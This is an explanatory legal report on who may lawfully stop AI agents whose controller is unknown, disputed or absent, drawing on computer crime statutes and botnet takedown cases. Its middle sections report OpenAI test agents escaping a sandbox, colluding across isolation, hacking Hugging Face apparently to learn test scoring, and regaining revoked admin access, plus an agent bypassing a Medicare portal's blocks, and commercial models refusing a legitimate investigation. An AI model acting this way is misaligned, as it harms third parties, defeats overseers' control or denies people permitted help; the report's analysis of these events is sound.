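# Legal authority to intervene on AI systems whose controller is disputed or unknown

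## Why stopping an AI system needs legal authority

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision, using tools such as code, web browsers and online accounts. When an agent does harm, the usual remedy is for the people who run it to switch it off. If nobody can find those people, they disagree about who is in charge, or nobody is left who can switch it off, someone else has to step in, such as the police, a court, a cloud company or perhaps the victim. In American and British law, each of them needs a legal basis for acting, because disabling someone else's computer is ordinarily unlawful, even while it is doing damage.

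The controller of a system is the person or organisation that can direct, change or stop it in practice and is legally entitled to do so. Usually one party has both the power and the entitlement, but a thief with the password can control a system without being entitled to, and a company may be unable to control a system it is entitled to control because a departed engineer kept the only keys. An intervention is any act that stops, limits, isolates, seizes or alters a system without its controller's consent. The host is the firm whose servers, network or building the system runs on, and it may have no say in what the system does.

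### The test case

Suppose an agent is breaking into hospital systems from a server in the United States that somebody rented under a false name. The hospitals can see which server the traffic comes from but not who is behind it, and the agent could copy itself to a host abroad within an hour.

In a variant of the case, the renter is a real company that developed the agent, and two other companies claim the agent after a contested takeover. One says it bought the developer, including the agent, and wants the agent deleted. The other says the sale was void and nobody may touch its property.

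The example is invented, but parts of it have precedents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion by AI agents without knowing whose they were. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without a data centre, and cites Anthropic research from October 2026. The agent in the test case would need only a second rented server to copy itself.

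### What the law forbids by default

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). People often call it an anti-hacking law, though the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* points out that it covers more than hacking. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a "protected computer" without authorisation. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Protected computers include practically every server on the internet, because the term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including some outside the United States.

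Suppose a hospital's security team finds a flaw in the rented server, gets in and deletes the agent. The team has sent a command intended to make a program unavailable, without permission from anyone entitled to give it. A good motive is no exception to the offence. The maximum sentence for a first offence is ten years if the act causes losses of $5,000 in a year or one of several other listed harms, and one year if it does not. One of the listed harms is the actual or potential impairment of somebody's medical care, which could result if the agent was deleted halfway through rewriting patient records. Above similar thresholds, anyone who suffers loss can also sue within two years, which could include another customer whose business ran on the same machine.

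A prosecutor seems unlikely to charge the hospital. But the hospital's lawyers have to advise it before it acts, and their guess about what a prosecutor would do doesn't give it legal permission.

Subsection (f) of the statute exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The exemption does not cover private firms. It also does not seem to give the agencies any new power, since the activity must already be lawful on some other ground; the Congressional Research Service describes it as covering "otherwise permissible law enforcement activities". Under the same section, a court can confiscate property used in the offence when it sentences a convicted person, but that does not help while nobody knows whom to charge.

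British law is much the same. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, someone commits an offence if they make a computer do anything with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. They commit a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, if they knowingly do something unauthorised and either intend to impair a computer's operation or are reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment counts, so freezing an AI agent for an afternoon falls under the same section as erasing it. Since 2015, a further offence has covered unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, including disruption of health services. It carries up to fourteen years, or life if the damage includes death, illness or injury.

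The Act exempts conduct that another enactment authorises or requires. In England and Wales, that authority must come from written legislation, while in Scotland it can also come from any "rule of law". A general defence might help someone already on trial, but an English official who wants permission beforehand has to find it in a statute or regulation. The Act also applies to people outside the country if the case has a significant link with it. An American team that accessed a British host to delete the agent's copy could therefore face both countries' computer crime laws for the same act.

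A server is also somebody's property, and interfering with it can be a civil wrong. American courts have applied trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers wrongful interference with another person's movable goods, to disputes between computer operators. Perez describes how eBay obtained an injunction in 2000 against a company whose automated crawler kept visiting its site, and how the California Supreme Court held in 2003, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, that the tort does not cover messages that neither damage a computer nor impair its functioning. Shutting a server down clearly impairs its functioning. Blocking the agent at the hospital's own firewall is much safer legally, since the hospital decides who gets into its own machines, but even that can lead to a lawsuit. LinkedIn and the data-scraping firm hiQ litigated over one such block for more than five years.

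Governments face these rules too, along with others that bind only them. Britain's *Police Act 1997* provides that interference with property is not unlawful if an authorisation under the Act covers it, which implies that the police need authorisation for interference that would otherwise be unlawful. The authorising officer must specify the action and the property, and must believe that the action is necessary. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts normally expect officers to get a warrant first, with an exception for emergencies. English law also allows police to enter premises without a warrant to save life, limb or property, but they may search only as far as that purpose reasonably requires (Clark, 2006, *Entry and search without warrant*). Because this power covers premises, it is better suited to physically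 entering a data centre than to accessing a system remotely.

### Ordering a person, or acting on the machine

A court or agency can stop an AI system by ordering its controller to shut it down and punishing disobedience. Computer crime statutes hardly matter in that case, because a controller needs nobody's permission to switch off its own system. The alternative is to act on the machine directly, by logging in and deleting the agent, seizing the hardware, or having the host cut the connection. This works without the controller's cooperation, but the default rules forbid it.

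An order to the host is an intermediate case. It binds an identified person who can shut the system down, but for the controller it is still an intervention, and the host will want to know who is responsible if the order was wrong. Digital systems often divide these roles between different parties. As Perez writes, "the party a court can bind may not be the party that holds it".

The less anyone knows about an AI system's controller, the more directly others have to intervene to stop it. Legal authority is therefore most needed when the controller, whose consent would have made it unnecessary, is missing.

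### Unknown, disputed and absent controllers

A controller is unknown when someone runs the system but the people affected and the authorities cannot tell who it is in time to act. A court order then fails because a court officer has no one to deliver the papers to. Given a month, investigators might trace the false name through payment records, but in the test case they have an hour. Technical identity checks may not identify the controller either. According to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols for agents can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

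When control is disputed, two or more identified parties each claim the right to direct or stop the system. Unlike an unknown controller, they are easy to serve with court papers, but the host can't be sure whose consent is valid. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* treats access as unauthorised unless the person gaining it is entitled to control that access or has consent from someone who is. When the buyer in the takeover variant asks the host to delete the agent, the request authorises the deletion only if the buyer owns the agent, which is what the two companies dispute. If a court later finds for the other company, the host will have destroyed that company's property. A British engineer who honestly relied on the buyer's word probably has an answer to a criminal charge of unauthorised access, since the offence requires knowledge that the access was unauthorised, but that may not defeat the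 other company's claim for its losses. Without a court order, the host has to guess who owns the agent. Given a day, a court can order both claimants to stop the agent and let them argue about ownership afterwards.

A controller is absent when no one can direct the system any longer, for example because its keys no longer exist or its owner has been dissolved. A court order to stop the system then fails even if the builder is known and willing to help, because no one is able to obey it, and threatening punishment doesn't change that. The only remaining option is to act on the system directly.

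From the outside, an AI system with an unknown controller looks the same as one with no controller. If the person behind the false name had died last week, the hospitals would still receive the same traffic, and the police might spend the hour looking for someone who is dead.

### Systems that may have no owner

Some writers expect absent controllers to become common in AI. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns money, pays for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner's death. When it harms someone, there is no responsible person to find. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, makes a similar argument in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner. Weinstock thinks agents become wolves when they report to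 other agents through so many layers that no link to a human remains. He compares agents that people launch and forget to stray dogs.

There is little evidence so far of dangerous, ownerless AI agents. Weinstock himself calls the known harms, such as mass-deleted emails and a stolen crypto wallet, limited and trivial. An agent may also have an owner even if nobody can identify them.

Leibo and colleagues propose a remedy modeled on maritime law, which lets courts arrest a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the claim, even if its owner is in another country behind a chain of shell companies. They would give some AI agents a narrow legal personhood, with a stable address where courts can reach them, so that a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

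*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) gives reasons to think that a court can stop an agent without treating it as a legal person. AI systems are legal objects, not persons, wherever the law has settled the question, and lawsuits against objects are old. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), naming the casks let the court decide who could have them, whoever the owners were, without supposing that the wine had duties. A ruling of this kind, called *in rem* ("against the thing"), binds everyone with an interest in the object. The paper does say that some future systems will be hard to treat as objects, but its examples are cases such as robot companions and inheritance. On its account, a court could deal with the rented server without deciding anything about personhood. Making the agent a legal person with assets might help the hospitals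 collect damages, but that is a separate problem from stopping the attack.

The main weakness of the ship analogy is that a court can act only on things within its reach. Unlike wine in a warehouse, an AI agent may be on a foreign server within an hour, and a ruling about the American server does not affect a copy there.

### How often authority is what is missing

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to count how often harmful AI systems keep running for lack of legal authority to stop them, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, as it stood in May 2026. Of 1,480 incidents, Perez used 80 to develop the coding scheme and coded the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read each incident separately and answered the same fixed questions: whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system,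 and whether something could have. Perez settled disagreements using rules written before resolving the full set and decided the hard cases personally. AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| No stop: one was available and nobody used it | 340 |
| No stop: legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
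| No stop: the technology was missing | 126 |

About 80 per cent of the incidents involved no stop. The definition is strict, since an apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete does not count. Missing authority accounts for 506 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a little over half. Its share reaches four fifths only if one excludes the 340 cases where somebody could have acted and didn't. The 241 stops came mostly from company decisions, agency orders, courts or platforms, while automatic cut-offs inside the system account for 32.

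The division between legal and technical gaps is the least reliable part of the study, as Perez acknowledges. Before any correction, the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of cases, and there is no figure for how often they agreed on whether law or technology was missing. Perez also coded deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, but a reader who thinks the main difficulty is filtering such content reliably would count many of those cases as technical gaps. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed, five needed changing. The database also holds only reported harms, and a system that someone stopped in time is less likely to appear in it, so 80 per cent is not a rate for AI in general.

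The pattern reverses for agentic systems. Perez found 35 incidents in which an agentic system could have been stopped if the means had existed, and in 30 of them the missing piece was technology. Fifteen of those 30 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they are a reason to be wary of applying the 506 to programs like the one attacking the hospitals. In the test case, unlike most of these agentic incidents, the technology to stop the system is available for the next hour. The host can disconnect the server, but it is unclear who has the authority to make it do so.

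### Four questions

The same four questions apply to any intervention.

1. Who may act?
2. On what evidence?
3. With what protection afterwards?
4. Reviewed by whom, and when?

Deciding who may act includes deciding what legal power they would use. An emergency power is a legal power that applies only when a stated danger exists or is declared, usually with fewer checks beforehand. A pre-authorised intervention is one that a statute, standing order or warrant allows in advance, so no further permission is needed at the time. Without either, the hospitals or the police can ask a judge for an *ex parte* order, which is made after hearing only the side requesting it. If the controller is unknown, there is no other side to hear. Even if the controller is known, an hour might be too short to hear both sides.

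The hospitals' logs show the server's address, but not whether it is the source of the attack or another victim that the agent is working through, nor who else depends on it. Meeting a demanding standard of proof would use up the hour, but with a loose standard, responders would sometimes take a machine offline that wasn't the source. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

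A statute may shield the intervener from liability in advance. An indemnity, or retroactive immunity, is a law passed afterwards that does the same for acts that were, or may have been, unlawful. Necessity is a plea that an otherwise unlawful act was the only way to avert a grave and imminent harm. Individuals can raise a version of it in domestic courts, and states have another in international law. Someone who relies on necessity learns whether the plea succeeds only after acting. Other people may need protection too, such as a customer on the same server who lost a week's orders and wants compensation.

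Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official act was lawful. A private firm that shuts down a system faces an ordinary lawsuit instead. If a judge examines the evidence before the stop, a mistake does little harm. In the test case, any full hearing comes months after the agent is gone, and what the court can still do depends largely on how the intervener stopped the agent. If the police deleted it and a judge later rules that they had no power to do so, the judge can award money to the rightful owner, if one comes forward, but can order the agent's return only if somebody kept a copy.

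## The Hugging Face intrusion: attackers with no known operator

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face's servers, and for about a week nobody knew whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and did not know they had attacked another company. Unlike the person in the test case, who uses a false name, OpenAI wasn't hiding, and it stopped the agents itself once it understood what they had done. The delay therefore came almost entirely from missing knowledge.

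### From the attack to the admission

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents escaped to the public internet on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

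METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. According to Perez, they found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR and Redwood thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

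Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and announced it on 16 July. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack and that it did not know which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, works from an OpenAI conference talk and puts this contact on 16 July.)

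On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research network. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attacker took them, and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies compared their findings and worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

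OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but the link to Hugging Face came out of the conversation about credentials. There is little independent evidence on these events. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. The detailed account of the warnings before those dates, and of the week it took to find the source, comes from OpenAI itself.

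### What Hugging Face could do on its own network

Hugging Face closed the flaw the agents had used, removed them from its servers, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It needed nobody's permission, since the machines were its own, and it didn't have to identify the attacker or meet any standard of proof. If it had cancelled an honest user's credentials by mistake, that user would have had to get new ones and might at most have had a complaint under the terms of service.

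Hugging Face could also study the attack freely, since no law stopped it from reading its own logs. The logs recorded more than 17,000 actions on its systems, and it used AI models to reconstruct events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own servers.

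Hugging Face had the right to act only within its own network. The agents attacked indirectly, partly through an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and they kept files in an account belonging to a user of another service. If Hugging Face had broken into the Modal customer's application to disable it, the company would have faced the same criminal law as the hospital team that deletes the agent in the test case. The customer was also a victim. Disabling the application would not have stopped the agents, because they ran on OpenAI's hardware and could look for another route.

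The address Hugging Face found for an OpenAI server was similarly misleading. The agents had taken over that server too, so an outsider who saw the address would have had good reason to think OpenAI was another victim, and hacking back would have meant attacking the only company able to stop the agents.

Hugging Face could lawfully ask the other companies for help. Modal's customer could shut down its own application, and the other service's user could close the account. Hugging Face could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for damages and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. American plaintiffs can sue defendants they cannot yet name as "Does" and ask the court for subpoenas to identify them. Such a suit might have produced the hosts' records within weeks, but the intrusion lasted less than three days.

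Hugging Face did report the incident to law enforcement agencies, without naming them.

### What an authority could have ordered before 20 July

Investigators could have demanded records from the companies whose services the agents had passed through, which might have led them to OpenAI. A judge could perhaps have ordered one of those companies to disconnect the machine the agents were using. Courts have also issued warrants and orders against the infrastructure of hidden operators, mostly in botnet cases. Each of these steps targets a particular machine or account, and the agents had several they could use.

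Nobody could have ordered the agents themselves to stop, because the order would have had to go to OpenAI, which nobody suspected. No regulator had a general power to halt a dangerous AI system while looking for its owner. Perez finds that Congress has not enacted a regime for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws impose duties such as reporting and assessment but give no one the power to interrupt a system. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but does not specify who may order a system stopped.

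An emergency power might not have helped either. When Hugging Face went public, the intrusion into its systems was over, and an official asked to approve urgent action would have seen a contained incident. Nobody outside OpenAI could see that the agents were still running. On 19 July some of them gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own servers. In a separate test run, agents using another unreleased model regained administrator access that OpenAI believed it had closed off. Agents also created connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

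### Whether earlier attribution would have changed the legal position

If Hugging Face had known on 11 July that the agents were OpenAI's, it could have telephoned OpenAI and asked it to stop them, though it would still have had no right to enter OpenAI's machines. If OpenAI had refused, Hugging Face could have asked a court for an emergency injunction against a named American company with lawyers and assets. Courts can sometimes grant such injunctions within a day.

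The call might have been possible on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer. Hugging Face found OpenAI's server address during its investigation, but neither company has said when. If it already had the address when they first spoke, sharing it could have shortened the search by three days.

Attributing the attack to OpenAI would have weakened the criminal case, though. The offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that best fit the attack require intent. Even the offence of recklessly causing damage applies only if the access was intentional. An unknown hacker who sends 700 agents into a company's servers almost certainly means to get in. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, and nothing in the published accounts so far contradicts this. A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI had deliberately removed the agents' safeguards and told them to break into systems,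 but the systems it told them to break into were test targets.

The civil claim under the Act has the same difficulty, since it depends on a violation of the Act. Hugging Face would probably have done better with negligence, an ordinary claim that someone's carelessness caused foreseeable harm. It has shown little public interest in suing. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's announcement that he was grateful for the collaboration.

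OpenAI's legal position changed once it knew, because a company that lets agents continue after learning that they are inside someone else's servers will find it hard to call the access unintended.

### What OpenAI's duty to stop rested on

As the controller, OpenAI was free to switch the agents off at any time, but it is less clear whether it was obliged to. No federal statute required a developer to stop a system that had escaped from its test environment, although members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month.

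Negligence law is the most plausible source of a duty, and much would depend on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. That day agents also used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a page on the site, though OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack. On 27 June a security alert led responders to one of the cyber tests, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server, and it shut the server down. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

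Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several chances. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and reports that its incident response leaders did not understand what the messages between agents meant. That may be a weak defence, since American courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. But negligence law mainly provides compensation afterwards. It gave nobody outside OpenAI a right to insist on 27 June that the test stop, and nobody outside knew about the test.

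Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item summarising a Politico report, describes a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI also accepted security commitments when California cleared its restructuring. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. California could presumably enforce the agreement, but requiring a committee to review models is very different from requiring OpenAI to stop a test within hours.

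Stopping the models took time even though their controller was willing. OpenAI halted the tests on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down. If a court had ordered OpenAI on 20 July to stop every version, the company would have been in breach for nine days without realising it. OpenAI kept the models in restricted storage instead of deleting them, so a court or an investigator should still be able to examine them.

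### Inquiries and the California lawsuit

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered them. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats take over the Senate and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027, so Hawley would then need their support to compel answers.

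California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld the details. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also said the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

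Bonta makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim seems to require proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into a computer, the requirement that makes a criminal case difficult.

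The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalties are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, though the court might count misleading statements or individual agents instead.

No court had ruled on the case when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared. If the nuisance claim succeeds, state attorneys general could try to stop unsafe testing before another intrusion, but they would still need to know which company was doing the testing.

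### The Medicare portal: 84 days

OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack found an earlier case. On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get data from an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The site blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the block (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agent reached non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, wrote files to an internal server. The site holds no patient records, and the Australian government and OpenAI both report no sign that the agent accessed patient records elsewhere.

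OpenAI spotted the activity in August. It told the government by email to a public mailbox for security reports on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | Week of 13 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 20 July | August |
| Victim learned who was responsible | 20 July | 10 September |

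Hugging Face at least knew it was under attack. For most of the summer, neither the Australian government nor OpenAI knew that anything had happened, so even a broad emergency power would have gone unused. The agent wasn't disguised, but no one was trying to trace it.

Better monitoring by either side might have caught the agent in June. A legal duty to report could have shortened the delay only after OpenAI found the activity in August. OpenAI attributed that later delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The government agency that runs the site then took five days to pass the report to the national cyber security centre, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing further delays in Canberra. The public heard about the breach on 24 September.

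Australia has set up a task force to consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether its laws suit AI systems that act on their own. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion (Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). This wouldn't require new legislation, but as in the Hugging Face case, prosecutors would probably have to ask whether anyone intended the agent to get in, and any conviction would come long after the agent had finished.

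## Botnets: court orders against hidden operators

Hugging Face could clean its own servers but had no right to touch anyone else's. Since 2011, American investigators have, with a judge's permission, sent commands to thousands of other people's computers, often without being able to name the person who had taken them over.

A botnet is a network of computers, called bots, that malicious software has put under someone else's remote control. In the simplest design, every bot regularly contacts a command server for instructions, finding the server through a domain name or a fixed numerical address. Whoever runs that server can tell the bots to flood a website with traffic, steal passwords or relay other attacks. The owners of the infected computers are entitled to stop the malware, but most don't know it is there, according to Justice Department court papers. The operator, who has no right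 to run the malware, could stop it at any time.

### Why the operator usually has no name

Botnet operators rent servers under false names, often abroad, and connect to them through other people's machines. Some botnets exist mainly to provide that cover. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, sworn in December 2023, describes the KV botnet, a network of old home and office routers infected by hackers working for the Chinese state. The hackers' traffic appeared to come from an American router near the next victim.

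Investigators can also find a command server long before they can prove who runs it. In March 2026 Defense Department investigators seized domains and virtual servers behind four botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices such as webcams and routers. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) noted that the government did not name the operators. Brian Krebs, the journalist who writes the site, had already named a Canadian as an operator of one of the botnets. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) reported that the man said someone was impersonating him. The investigators did not have to resolve that dispute before acting, because a warrant to seize a server requires evidence that someone used it in a crime, but not evidence of who did.

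### Coreflood, 2011

The Coreflood program recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. Justice Department officials estimated in *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* that it had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. The FBI found five command servers in the United States and 29 domain names that led the infected computers to them.

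If the government had only seized the servers, Coreflood would have kept running and collecting passwords on each infected computer even with no server responding, and the operators might have regained control later. The government therefore wanted to respond to the bots itself with a command to stop, which would go to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not agreed to receive it.

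On 11 April 2011 prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil suit against 13 "John Does", alleging wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. An ordinary injunction was of little use because the defendants were not going to obey it. But the federal statute that lets the government sue to stop a continuing fraud also allows the judge to "take such other action" as is needed to prevent "continuing and substantial injury" to the people it protects. That gave the court a basis to authorise the government to act on the machines.

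The judge granted a temporary restraining order on 12 April after hearing only the government, and the court kept the papers secret until the next day. If the operators had learned of the request, they could have sent the bots a new version of Coreflood that looked for its instructions somewhere else. The Register (2011) reported that no American law enforcement agency had previously asked a court for permission to control a seized botnet through a substitute server. Dutch police had done something similar the year before.

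On the day of the order, agents seized the servers and domains under separate criminal warrants and switched on two substitute servers. Cyber Law Tracker (2011) described a plan for a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, to run the substitute servers under police supervision. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, so the effect lasted only as long as a substitute server was available to send the command again.

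The government did not read anything stored on the computers, so it never learned exactly how many there were. Identified owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood.

The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) describes how prosecutors served court papers on 13 unknown defendants. They emailed the complaint and orders to each defendant's last known address on 13 April and the summons two days later. They sent paper copies by courier on 20 April, except to addresses they knew were false, and posted everything on two government websites. They also pointed to press coverage as far away as Moscow. None of the defendants appeared. The prosecutors argued that their sworn statements were sufficient proof because no one had disputed them, and the court continued the order as a preliminary injunction.

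After ten days, daily contacts from infected American computers had fallen by nearly 90 per cent. These are the government's own figures, and contacts are an imperfect measure because one computer can make contact several times a day or not at all. Contacts from foreign computers, which received no stop command, also fell by more than 75 per cent. Seizing the servers probably caused much of the decline, because Coreflood could no longer update itself and antivirus firms could catch up with it. The FBI had also warned more owners in the United States than abroad, which may explain some of the difference between the two figures.

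The stop command was still useful while owners cleaned up their computers. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could investigate the damage without passwords leaking.

Prosecutors were more careful about deleting the program than about pausing it, and sent an uninstall command only to computers whose owners had consented in writing, about 19,000 in total. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*, an FBI agent testified that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95 per cent and that the bureau was not asking for permission to remove the program from the remaining computers.

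The government reused the method against the GameOver Zeus botnet in 2014. In 2017 it obtained a similar order in *U.S. v. Levashov* against a named man whom Spanish police were holding. The government can therefore obtain such an order whether or not it knows who the operator is.

### Rule 41(b)(6): one warrant for computers in many places

The government needed a civil suit against the Coreflood botnet partly because Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let a magistrate judge approve searches only within the judge's own district, one of 94 federal districts. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* explained that this limit caused the most trouble when a suspect had hidden a computer's location, because investigators could not tell which court to ask.

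An amendment in force since 1 December 2016 lets a judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred issue a warrant for remote access to computers elsewhere. It applies in two situations:

- someone has concealed the computer's location "through technological means"; or
- the investigation concerns damage to protected computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

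The amendment changes which judge may issue the warrant. Investigators still need probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that a search will turn up evidence of a crime or things used to commit one. Caldwell, in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, defended the change for the Justice Department and pointed to three years of deliberation and public testimony. At a hearing whose transcript the U.S. Courts published, a witness objected that the amendment would expand a "controversial, invasive, and potentially damaging" technique without regulating it. The objection is fair, because the amendment doesn't limit what investigators may change once they are inside a computer, and judges have to set those limits in each warrant.

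After carrying out the warrant, the officer must make "reasonable efforts" to give a copy of it to the person whose property investigators searched or whose information they took, by any means reasonably likely to reach them, including electronic ones. A judge can let investigators delay this notice, normally for up to 30 days, or longer if the facts justify it.

### From web shells to routers

In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return later. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March, but these did not remove web shells already installed. On 9 April the FBI applied to a court in Houston for a warrant. Its agents then opened the shells, copied each one as evidence and sent the server a command to delete it. By 13 April, when the government announced the operation, they had removed web shells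 from hundreds of servers. They did not repair the original flaws or look for other malware, so owners who did nothing were still exposed.

For the KV botnet, the FBI proposed to use the malware's own commands to find infected routers, since an uninfected router would not respond. It would then delete the malware and change some settings to make reinfection harder, though owners could reverse the changes. It had tested the delete command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet, and told the judge that legitimate files were unaffected.

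Under the warrant, all of this was a seizure. The FBI reasoned that the hackers had used the routers to commit crimes, that the government may seize property used in crimes even from innocent owners, and that meaningfully interfering with a router counts as seizing it. The Supreme Court has long allowed warrants against innocent third parties. Rule 41 permits warrants to "seize or copy electronically stored information", and changing a router's settings fits that wording less easily. In the FBI's favour, the committee that drafted the amendment expected investigators to install software on victims' computers, which is more intrusive than what the FBI asked to do.

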